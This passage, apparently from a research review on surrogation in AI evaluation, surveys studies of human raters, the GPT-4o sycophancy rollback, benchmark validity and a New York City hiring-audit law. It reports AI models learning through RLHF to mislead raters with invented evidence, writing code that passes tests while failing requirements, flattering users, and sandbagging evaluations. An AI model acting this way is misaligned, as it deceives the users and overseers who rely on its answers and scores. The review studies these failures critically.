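She might still be doing so for her bonus. To check, the firm could remove the score from pay at some randomly chosen branches and pay evaluators there a little for accurate forecasts that their superiors never see. If those evaluators still gave the score too much weight, that would be much better evidence of belief. It could also be habit, so the firm should repeat the exercise some months later, when a habit would probably have weakened.

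An AI developer could use the same design, with serious failures after release as the outcome. It would have no outcome data for versions that its reviewers held back, which are the cases where a careful reviewer and a surrogating one are most likely to disagree. Testing some of those versions with a small, supervised group of users would provide some of the missing data.

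## Studies of people who rate AI answers

Research on people who rate AI answers studies evaluators rather than managers or auditors, but most of it examines cues such as confidence, agreement and length, so it provides only indirect evidence of surrogation. A few studies gave people a designated measure, either a rubric or a set of software checks, and come closer to testing for surrogation.

### Confident wording and missed errors

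*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of how an answer's tone affects people's ratings. The researchers had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers assertive or cautious and others complex or simple. One group of online crowdworkers marked specific errors, such as false statements, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The workers supplied 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

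The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. Complex wording barely changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, although the researchers found fewer errors in complex answers. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't neutral judges, because they had designed the experiment.

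In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely than others to be false, yet workers rated them lower for factual accuracy. The researchers suspect that workers first form a general impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, a worker asked whether an answer is accurate may instead be judging whether it seems good, which is attribute substitution on a cue.

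### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human ratings encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer of each pair. They used a language model to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced the workers' choices.

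Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer the workers preferred, but they also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that they preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. In the reward-model formula, raising that chance from 50% to 56% takes a lead of 0.24 points. Three features of that strength favoring the same answer would raise it to 67%.

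The same researchers also tested raters directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected it and one that persuasively endorsed it. The test was hard because the researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts and barred the workers from looking anything up. Workers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Lack of knowledge is a sufficient explanation, since a worker who can't check a claim has little to go on except how convincing it sounds.

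Later work has weakened the idea that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. In one check, the model's grades matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 items. They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and to Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

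| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what a sensible rater would do. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because users favored agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

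Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what each project asked its raters to do. HH-RLHF asked paid workers to imagine that they had written the request, while Chatbot Arena's voters were real users. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

A user who votes for an answer that takes her side in a quarrel may be reporting her taste accurately, without mistaking agreement for anything else. A developer makes a mistake if he then treats her vote as a measure of helpfulness and forgets that the two can differ. Such votes can affect a product, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

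### Wrong answers that win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, could teach the model to exploit whatever sways raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

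The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from judgements of similar reading answers and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the kind of checking that students did.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
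|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. With the specific reward, raters choosing between two options did worse than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests, even when it failed more of the full set of tests.

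In an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study's account of the cause. They found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The reward models' input left out the passages entirely, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave the full passages to both the reward model and a newer language model, which they had reason step by step. They retested only the version with the general reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the language model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

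The critics didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't undermine its measurements of the raters, who accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models, because its flaws meant the model could learn little except how to persuade.

The raters' mistakes don't look like surrogation either. A passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) is roughly 3,700 words, too many for most people to read carefully in three minutes. The freelancers used all the time they had. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) and still made more mistakes. A student who accepted a program because it passed her own three tests was relying on a kind of measure, but she had seen no evidence of what the tests missed.

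### Length, and what longer answers contain

Raters also tend to choose longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares AI systems that converse in speech, reports a 12.9% bias towards longer responses among human judges and a 17.3% bias among language-model judges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes several studies in which longer answers were over-represented among the answers raters chose.

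Length is a cue, but raters who prefer long answers may have good reason, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study of two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods made the models worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where raters favored the longer answer. If the extra length were only padding, making the models less sensitive to it should have hurt their predictions much less, at least where raters could recognize padding.

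In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written legal work. A language model wrote each piece under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. The better pieces were usually longer, so the researchers tried to separate length from quality in 300 follow-up comparisons, regenerating the lower-quality piece to be longer than the better one.

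They estimated the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an excellent piece as much as being shorter hurts it. In an invented example, lawyers choose the excellent piece 67% of the time when it is longer and 45% when it is shorter. The average is 56%, so quality adds 6 points to the 50% expected by chance, and being longer adds another 11. Length then accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent piece's 17-point advantage over chance when it is longer. The estimate from the real data was about 66%.

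The lawyers may still have had good reason for that two-thirds of their preference. A legal memo that covers unusual cases has to be longer, and the regenerated pieces may have gained substance as well as words. To show an error, researchers would have to lengthen an answer with material that the raters agreed, on inspection, was useless.

### Experts and lay raters

If lack of knowledge explains raters' mistakes, experts should judge differently from lay people, and in several recent studies they do. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings on 21 components of empathic communication and found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18. The researchers suggest that lay people may judge what a speaker seems to intend instead of the words used, which would be another case of raters substituting a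 cue for the quality they were asked to judge. But the crowdworkers lacked training in the theories that the experts used, so the two groups may have understood "empathy" differently.

Lay raters also disagree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had people judge how far AI replies soothed, reframed a problem or endorsed the user's view. Agreement between two experts was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on these qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between lay raters was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, though the researchers used a different statistic. Averaging the lay ratings helped, as it should when raters' errors are independent. The lay average agreed with the expert average at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41.

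*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found similarly weak agreement among 468 crowdworkers who judged 900 AI responses. Agreement between a worker's scores and the mean of the other workers' scores was 0.32, compared with 0.58 between a language model's scores and the workers' mean. The researchers tended to side with the model in cases where it and the workers disagreed, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

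Some raters may have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often invent an answer on the spot when a question requires one, especially on matters of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. We can't tell from inconsistency alone whether a rater is careless, confused or undecided. But a rater who never had a settled idea of harm can't be surrogating, because surrogation means losing sight of an idea one already had.

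### Raters who were given a rubric

*JudgmentBench* provides the best comparison of judging with and without a rubric. Its lawyers alternated between two methods, each using only one on a given task. For some of the 30 legal tasks, they scored three pieces of work with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For the others, they compared the pieces two at a time and chose the better one.

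| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that favored the higher-quality piece (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The researchers calculated the rank correlation after pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task, which cancels much of the individual error. A correlation of 1 means that the three levels of quality were ranked correctly, and swapping two neighboring levels lowers it to 0.5. Direct comparison therefore got most tasks entirely right, while the rubrics did only a little better than chance. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual judgements, at 12.7 points. The advantage of direct comparison also depends partly on length, as explained above.

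The lawyers who used the rubric may still have noticed differences in quality. About three-quarters of the time, pieces of different quality earned the same points on a criterion, so the rubrics may not have covered the differences that the researchers had introduced, a possibility Yang and colleagues accept. A lawyer could also have thought the lower-scoring piece was better, but the form had no place to say so. The scores show how well the rubric measures quality, but we don't know whether the lawyers believed the scores they gave.

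A smaller experiment in *RubricBench* (2026) had the same gap. Two people experienced in evaluating language models chose between answers to 100 requests, using either human-written or model-written rubrics. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with the model-written ones. Poor rubrics clearly led them to wrong verdicts, but the researchers had told them to use the rubrics, so they may have been following instructions even when they could see that a rubric favored the worse answer. Nobody asked them which answers they would have chosen for themselves.

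Written criteria sometimes have less influence than this. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers gave much the same ratings on all four. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement, their agreement with the experts was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. Agreement can fall below zero when two groups use different parts of the rating scale, so the negative figures may exaggerate the disagreement about which summaries were better.

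These crowdworkers did roughly the opposite of surrogating. They had four criteria to rate but seem to have rated their general impression instead, like the workers who marked irrelevant answers as inaccurate. If a company sees nearly identical scores on every criterion, it has more reason to worry about this than about raters who take its rubric too literally.

### Users who accept work that passes the checks

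*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting the four conditions. It studied people supervising an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits programs by itself. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without much checking. Many had done so deliberately, because the task mattered little, they were in a hurry, or the system had done well before. One said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem", and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when very busy she might not notice that she had stopped checking.

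People can reasonably choose to check less carefully when a task is low-stakes. Those who didn't notice they were checking less are more relevant to surrogation, but their memories of not noticing aren't very reliable evidence.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent and had to make sure the agent's program passed a set of automatic checks before submitting it. The researchers warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the program met every requirement. In two tasks, the agent's program passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants could read the requirements, inspect the code and run their own examples.

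Participants missed the defect in 43 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had caught the defect, so their confidence was a poor indicator of how well they had checked. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

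The checks were a designated measure, and participants knew that passing them wasn't enough, but many accepted the programs anyway. Two of the four conditions are less clearly met. The warning was general, so participants had to find the particular defect themselves. Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, so some participants probably lacked the skill to find them. Participants also benefited from accepting a program, because they could finish sooner.

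The study also had no group that worked without the automatic checks. Participants might have missed just as many defects if no one had told them the program had passed. Adding such a group would be simple, and if its members caught more defects, the pass result would probably explain why the other participants missed them.

Seeing a program fail may restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and overall participants caught hidden defects no more often after a visible failure than before one. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. By then participants had seen how their first programs performed, but they had also had more practice.

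### The missing experiment

No study described here gave raters a flawed rubric, took it away, and then checked whether they still judged by it. The experiment proposed below would do this, using a design adapted from Bentley's work with chess players.

Researchers would recruit people who can tell good answers from bad ones on problems with known solutions, such as short programming problems, and who pass a test of this skill without a rubric. The rubric would award points for a worked example, a step-by-step explanation and a list of limitations, but none for a correct program. The correct answer would earn more points in half of the pairs of answers, and the incorrect answer would earn more in the rest, called divergent pairs. The two answers in each pair would be similar in length and tone so that raters couldn't use those as cues.

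The raters would judge three batches of new pairs. Researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups.

| Group | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the rubric | Own judgement | Scores by the rubric | Own judgement |
| Only reads the rubric | Own judgement | Own judgement, with the rubric on screen | Own judgement |
| No rubric | Own judgement | Own judgement | Own judgement |

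Before the second batch, the first two groups would see an example of an incorrect program that earns full points on the rubric. This would give them usable information about the gap between the rubric and correctness, and make it harder to argue that they had sensibly learned from the rubric what experts value. In the first and third batches, no supervisor would see the raters' verdicts, and all raters would earn a small bonus for each correct choice, so following the rubric in the third batch would cost them money.

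Let L₁ be the share of divergent pairs in the first batch where a rater chooses the answer that the rubric favors, and L₃ the same share in the third. The estimate of surrogation is

(L₃ − L₁) for rubric users − (L₃ − L₁) for the group without a rubric.

If the share rose from 20% to 35% among rubric users and from 20% to 22% in the group without a rubric, the estimate would be 13 percentage points. A real preference for worked examples wouldn't inflate this figure, because it would affect the first batch as much as the third. Tiredness shouldn't inflate it either, because it should affect both groups. The second batch is left out of the formula because it would mostly show how well the rubric users follow instructions.

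The group that only reads the rubric would help separate attribute substitution from dissonance, since its members never have to give verdicts they disagree with. To test the role of time, researchers could give half of each group one minute per pair and the other half unlimited time. To help rule out habit, they could bring everyone back a week later to rate single answers from 0 to 10, so that nobody could just pick the answer with more rubric points.

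If individual raters' changes had a standard deviation of 17 points, the experiment would need 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 180 per group.

If rubric users returned to their original judgement in the third batch, companies could concentrate on writing better rubrics, because raters would still recognize a good answer when free to choose. If they kept favoring the answers with more points, a bad rubric could still affect their work after they moved to another project.

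A version about safety would be harder to run, because researchers would need answers whose harmfulness experts agree on and raters whose views of harm are fairly stable. They could select such raters by repeating some items in the first batch and excluding people who rated the same item differently. The results would then apply only to consistent raters, who may be a minority of the raters companies use.

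## Records of how AI developers decide

The evidence about AI developers comes from company statements, press reports, interviews and benchmark audits. Like the field evidence from banks, it shows what people measured and did more reliably than what they believed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, it described how it had decided to release the update.

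Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions run without any users, generally looked good, especially those on behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. But experienced model designers also talk to each new version, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery as such. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users.

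The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on what the testers had said. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The flattery seems to have come from several training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and raters often favour agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

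For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to this version daily. By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the model off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

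OpenAI spent the weekend after the release watching how people used the model. Based on what it saw, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results are good.

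### Was it surrogation?

The first of the four conditions holds, because OpenAI calls its offline evaluations "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users" and used the A/B test for much the same purpose. The third also holds, because the company acted on the good results.

The second condition depends on how clear the testers' warning was. A remark that a model feels off is hard to act on, because it doesn't identify the fault or how often it occurs. But staff interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries say a team had already identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in its channel but gave the people deciding on the release only a general impression.

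The fourth condition fails because OpenAI earns more when people use ChatGPT more, which gave it a commercial reason to prefer the version that brought them back. Nobody has published how the individual decision-makers were paid or judged.

It is therefore unclear whether the update was a case of surrogation. OpenAI's description of the decision is some evidence against it, because people who had forgotten that user approval and usefulness can differ would not have faced a dilemma. But OpenAI wrote that description a week later, when it needed to explain its decision. OpenAI also says that it would have had to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This suggests that the testers' doubts may have counted for less because they were expressed in words rather than numbers, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

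An example with invented numbers shows why the A/B result should have counted for little on this point. Suppose 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic. Users like 80% of the sound updates and 90% of the sycophantic ones, because flattery is pleasant. Testers feel uneasy about 20% of the sound updates and 70% of the sycophantic ones, and within each group their unease is independent of the A/B result. A good A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 11%. If the testers are also uneasy, the chance is 30%. A good A/B result therefore provides no reassurance about a fault that users enjoy, though someone who treats user approval as a measure of overall quality will find it reassuring.

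The calculation depends on how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine, which OpenAI hasn't said. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its second account. If testers were uneasy about 70% of the sound updates too, their doubts would be uninformative and the chance would stay at 11%. After a failure, people tend to remember the warnings that came true, so judging what the decision-makers believed would require notes from before the release recording what each of them expected and why.

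The withdrawal doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI responded to contrary evidence within three days, but by then that evidence included loud public complaints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version it restored was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, so restoring the earlier version looks like a deliberate trade-off.

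### How weak the measures are

Many of the measures developers use are poor. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, a common problem for qualities such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

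16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance. For instance, on a benchmark with 200 questions, the gap between scores of 80% and 77% is less than one standard error if the two models' errors are independent.

The review's exact percentages depend partly on who read the papers. When two reviewers judged the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review includes papers only up to 2024.

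The evaluation group METR has directly compared one measure, SWE-bench Verified, with what it stands for. SWE-bench Verified counts a programming task as solved if the AI's code passes a set of automated tests, but a software project accepts a change only if its maintainers, the people responsible for the code, think it is good enough. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 of the changes written by people, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing the AI systems' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

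After the correction, the approval rate was still 24 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some failed to fix the problem. However, the AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

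An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 solutions METR's staff checked by hand was ready to use. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that they needed an average of 26 minutes more work.

Tests can also be too strict. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks.

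*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could show progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model. If the correlation were 0.9, for example, capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores between models.

This correlation is sometimes justified, because a model that understands medicine better may give less dangerous advice. The score becomes misleading when people read it as evidence about a danger that capability doesn't reduce, such as a model's willingness to help a skilled attacker.

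Researchers can look for this problem by checking whether a benchmark agrees with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and differs from measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since adapted both checks for 56 AI benchmarks. The concern has also reached policy advisers. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reviewed about 110 critical studies. They cite *Safetywashing* alongside research on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test. Sandbagging could make a model seem less dangerous than it is, and a model that has only become more capable could seem to have become safer. But the review included only papers whose main subject was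 the faults of benchmarks, so it can't show how common those faults are.

### Developers who distrust the scores

The main evidence against widespread surrogation among practitioners is that many of them know their measures are poor. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development or policy. Those in product and policy rarely thought a good score was enough for an important decision. One had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Another became "very nervous" when colleagues said a score showed a model was ready to launch.

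A low benchmark score could end a project, but a high one usually led to more testing. Someone who treated the score as the quality itself would base a decision on a high score as readily as on a low one. These practitioners seem to have used benchmarks as a filter, which is a reasonable way to rely on them.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found similar attitudes among 19 people who build products on top of existing language models. One called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their work. Twelve began with vibe checks, and fifteen consulted specialists such as lawyers. Fourteen described working out what they wanted to assess before choosing how to measure it. One team, for example, decided that "useful" meant saving money or improving quality. A team that does this is deliberately keeping the construct in view.

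Testing by hand is also common outside companies. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of 51 volunteers said they had judged models by trying them on their own tasks. But the researchers recruited the volunteers through social media, which probably attracted people who enjoy experimenting with AI.

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by score. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. The claim that all eight used them this way is doubtful, since five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand and only three described using them to narrow down their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

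All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests. One thought them more reliable because they use real requests from users. But OpenAI's A/B test also used real requests, and it didn't detect the flattery. People who are rightly sceptical of one measure may trust another too much. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), a survey of people who build systems that write text, 89% agreed that measures based on how people use a released system can be reliable, compared with 56% for ratings by crowdworkers.

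Interviews can't show whether people discount scores as much as they say. The auditors with disclosure checklists didn't notice their own leniency, and a developer who sincerely calls benchmarks useless could still give a two-point lead too much weight when making a decision.

Evidence from people's actions is better, and some of it also counts against surrogation. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, and the maintainers still rejected many of them. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were more easily satisfied, perhaps because accepting a program let them finish sooner. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The maintainers were also experts on the code. METR's study likewise lacked a comparison group that didn't see the test results.

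OpenAI's audit is another example, because the company withdrew its recommendation that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro after finding the broken tasks. An organisation that had mistaken the score for programming ability would have had little reason to look for them. However, a developer loses little by dropping a benchmark on which leading models already score 80%, so this is weaker evidence than if OpenAI had dropped one that still made its models look better than its rivals'.

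### Competition, deadlines and missing information

Academic researchers treat scores as final more often than product teams do. One person interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher". This may reflect surrogation, but it may also reflect pressure to publish, since another interviewee explained that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Similarly, all three language researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best models, while researchers in other fields felt no such pressure. This difference between fields suggests that the focus on scores probably owes a good deal to what each field rewards, although the sample is tiny.

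The table gives the most likely explanation for several decisions and statements in these records.

| What people did | Most likely explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | Undecided | The testers' warning may have been vague, and OpenAI gained from higher use |
| OpenAI restored a version that was also too flattering | Competition | It wanted to keep the gains in maths, science and coding |
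| Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that differed substantially from the one it released | Competition | A higher rank attracts attention, whatever Meta's staff thought it meant |
| A product team hurried to substitute another version after disappointing scores | Deadline | The release was close |
| OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and later withdrew the recommendation | Missing information | The audit came after the recommendation |
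| A product team reported one accuracy score to colleagues who didn't know how it worked | Missing information | The colleagues couldn't see what the score left out |
| Developers named a metric when asked about their goals for quality | Possibly surrogation | They had little to gain from the answer |

The product team in the second-to-last row chose its score because it wanted a single number that everyone could follow. Its members knew that the number combined two kinds of error, but their colleagues received only the result, so the second condition fails for those colleagues. An organisation can therefore act on the score alone even if the people who calculate it understand its limits.

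The last row is the strongest candidate for surrogation. According to van der Maden and colleagues, the 2022 study of text-writing systems found that practitioners confused qualities with the metrics meant to measure them. When asked about their goals for quality, some talked about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Many practitioners in that study knew that automatic metrics have limits, and a research interview gave them no obvious reason to favour one. But those who mentioned perplexity may have been using shorthand, like a doctor who says that a patient's numbers are better but knows that the patient is still ill. Researchers could test this by asking such developers to choose between a system with better perplexity and one whose text they had preferred when they read it without seeing the scores.

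## What is known about auditors and regulators of AI

A law or contract usually states what auditors of AI must check, so they have less freedom than developers, who can try a model themselves if they distrust a benchmark. There is little evidence about how these auditors and their regulators make judgements, and most of it concerns a New York City law on hiring software and METR's reviews of the AI company Anthropic.

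### How a requirement becomes a measure

The word "audit" covers very different jobs. An auditor may only have to confirm that a company calculated a required figure correctly, or that it followed its own testing procedure. It is much harder to judge whether a company has enough evidence to claim that its model is safe.

Lawmakers tend to start with a construct such as fairness, which they can't enforce until someone defines it in a way that two auditors would apply alike. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection based its rules for the audit on a figure called the impact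 ratio, so candidates who want to know whether a tool is fair get that ratio.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that picks candidates, the selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects. The impact ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the invented example below, the tool selects applicants for interviews.

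| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Invited | 120 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 100 | 36 |
| Chance of an invitation if qualified | 50% | 24% |

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of discriminatory impact, so this tool would narrowly meet that threshold. But a qualified woman has less than half a qualified man's chance of an invitation. The tool can tell qualified men from unqualified ones, but it chooses among women no better than chance. None of this affects the ratio, because the formula doesn't include qualifications.

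When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, as many do, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviewed only those 20 would interview no women.

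The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply with the audit requirement by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Who complied

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and transparency notices from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't need to publish.

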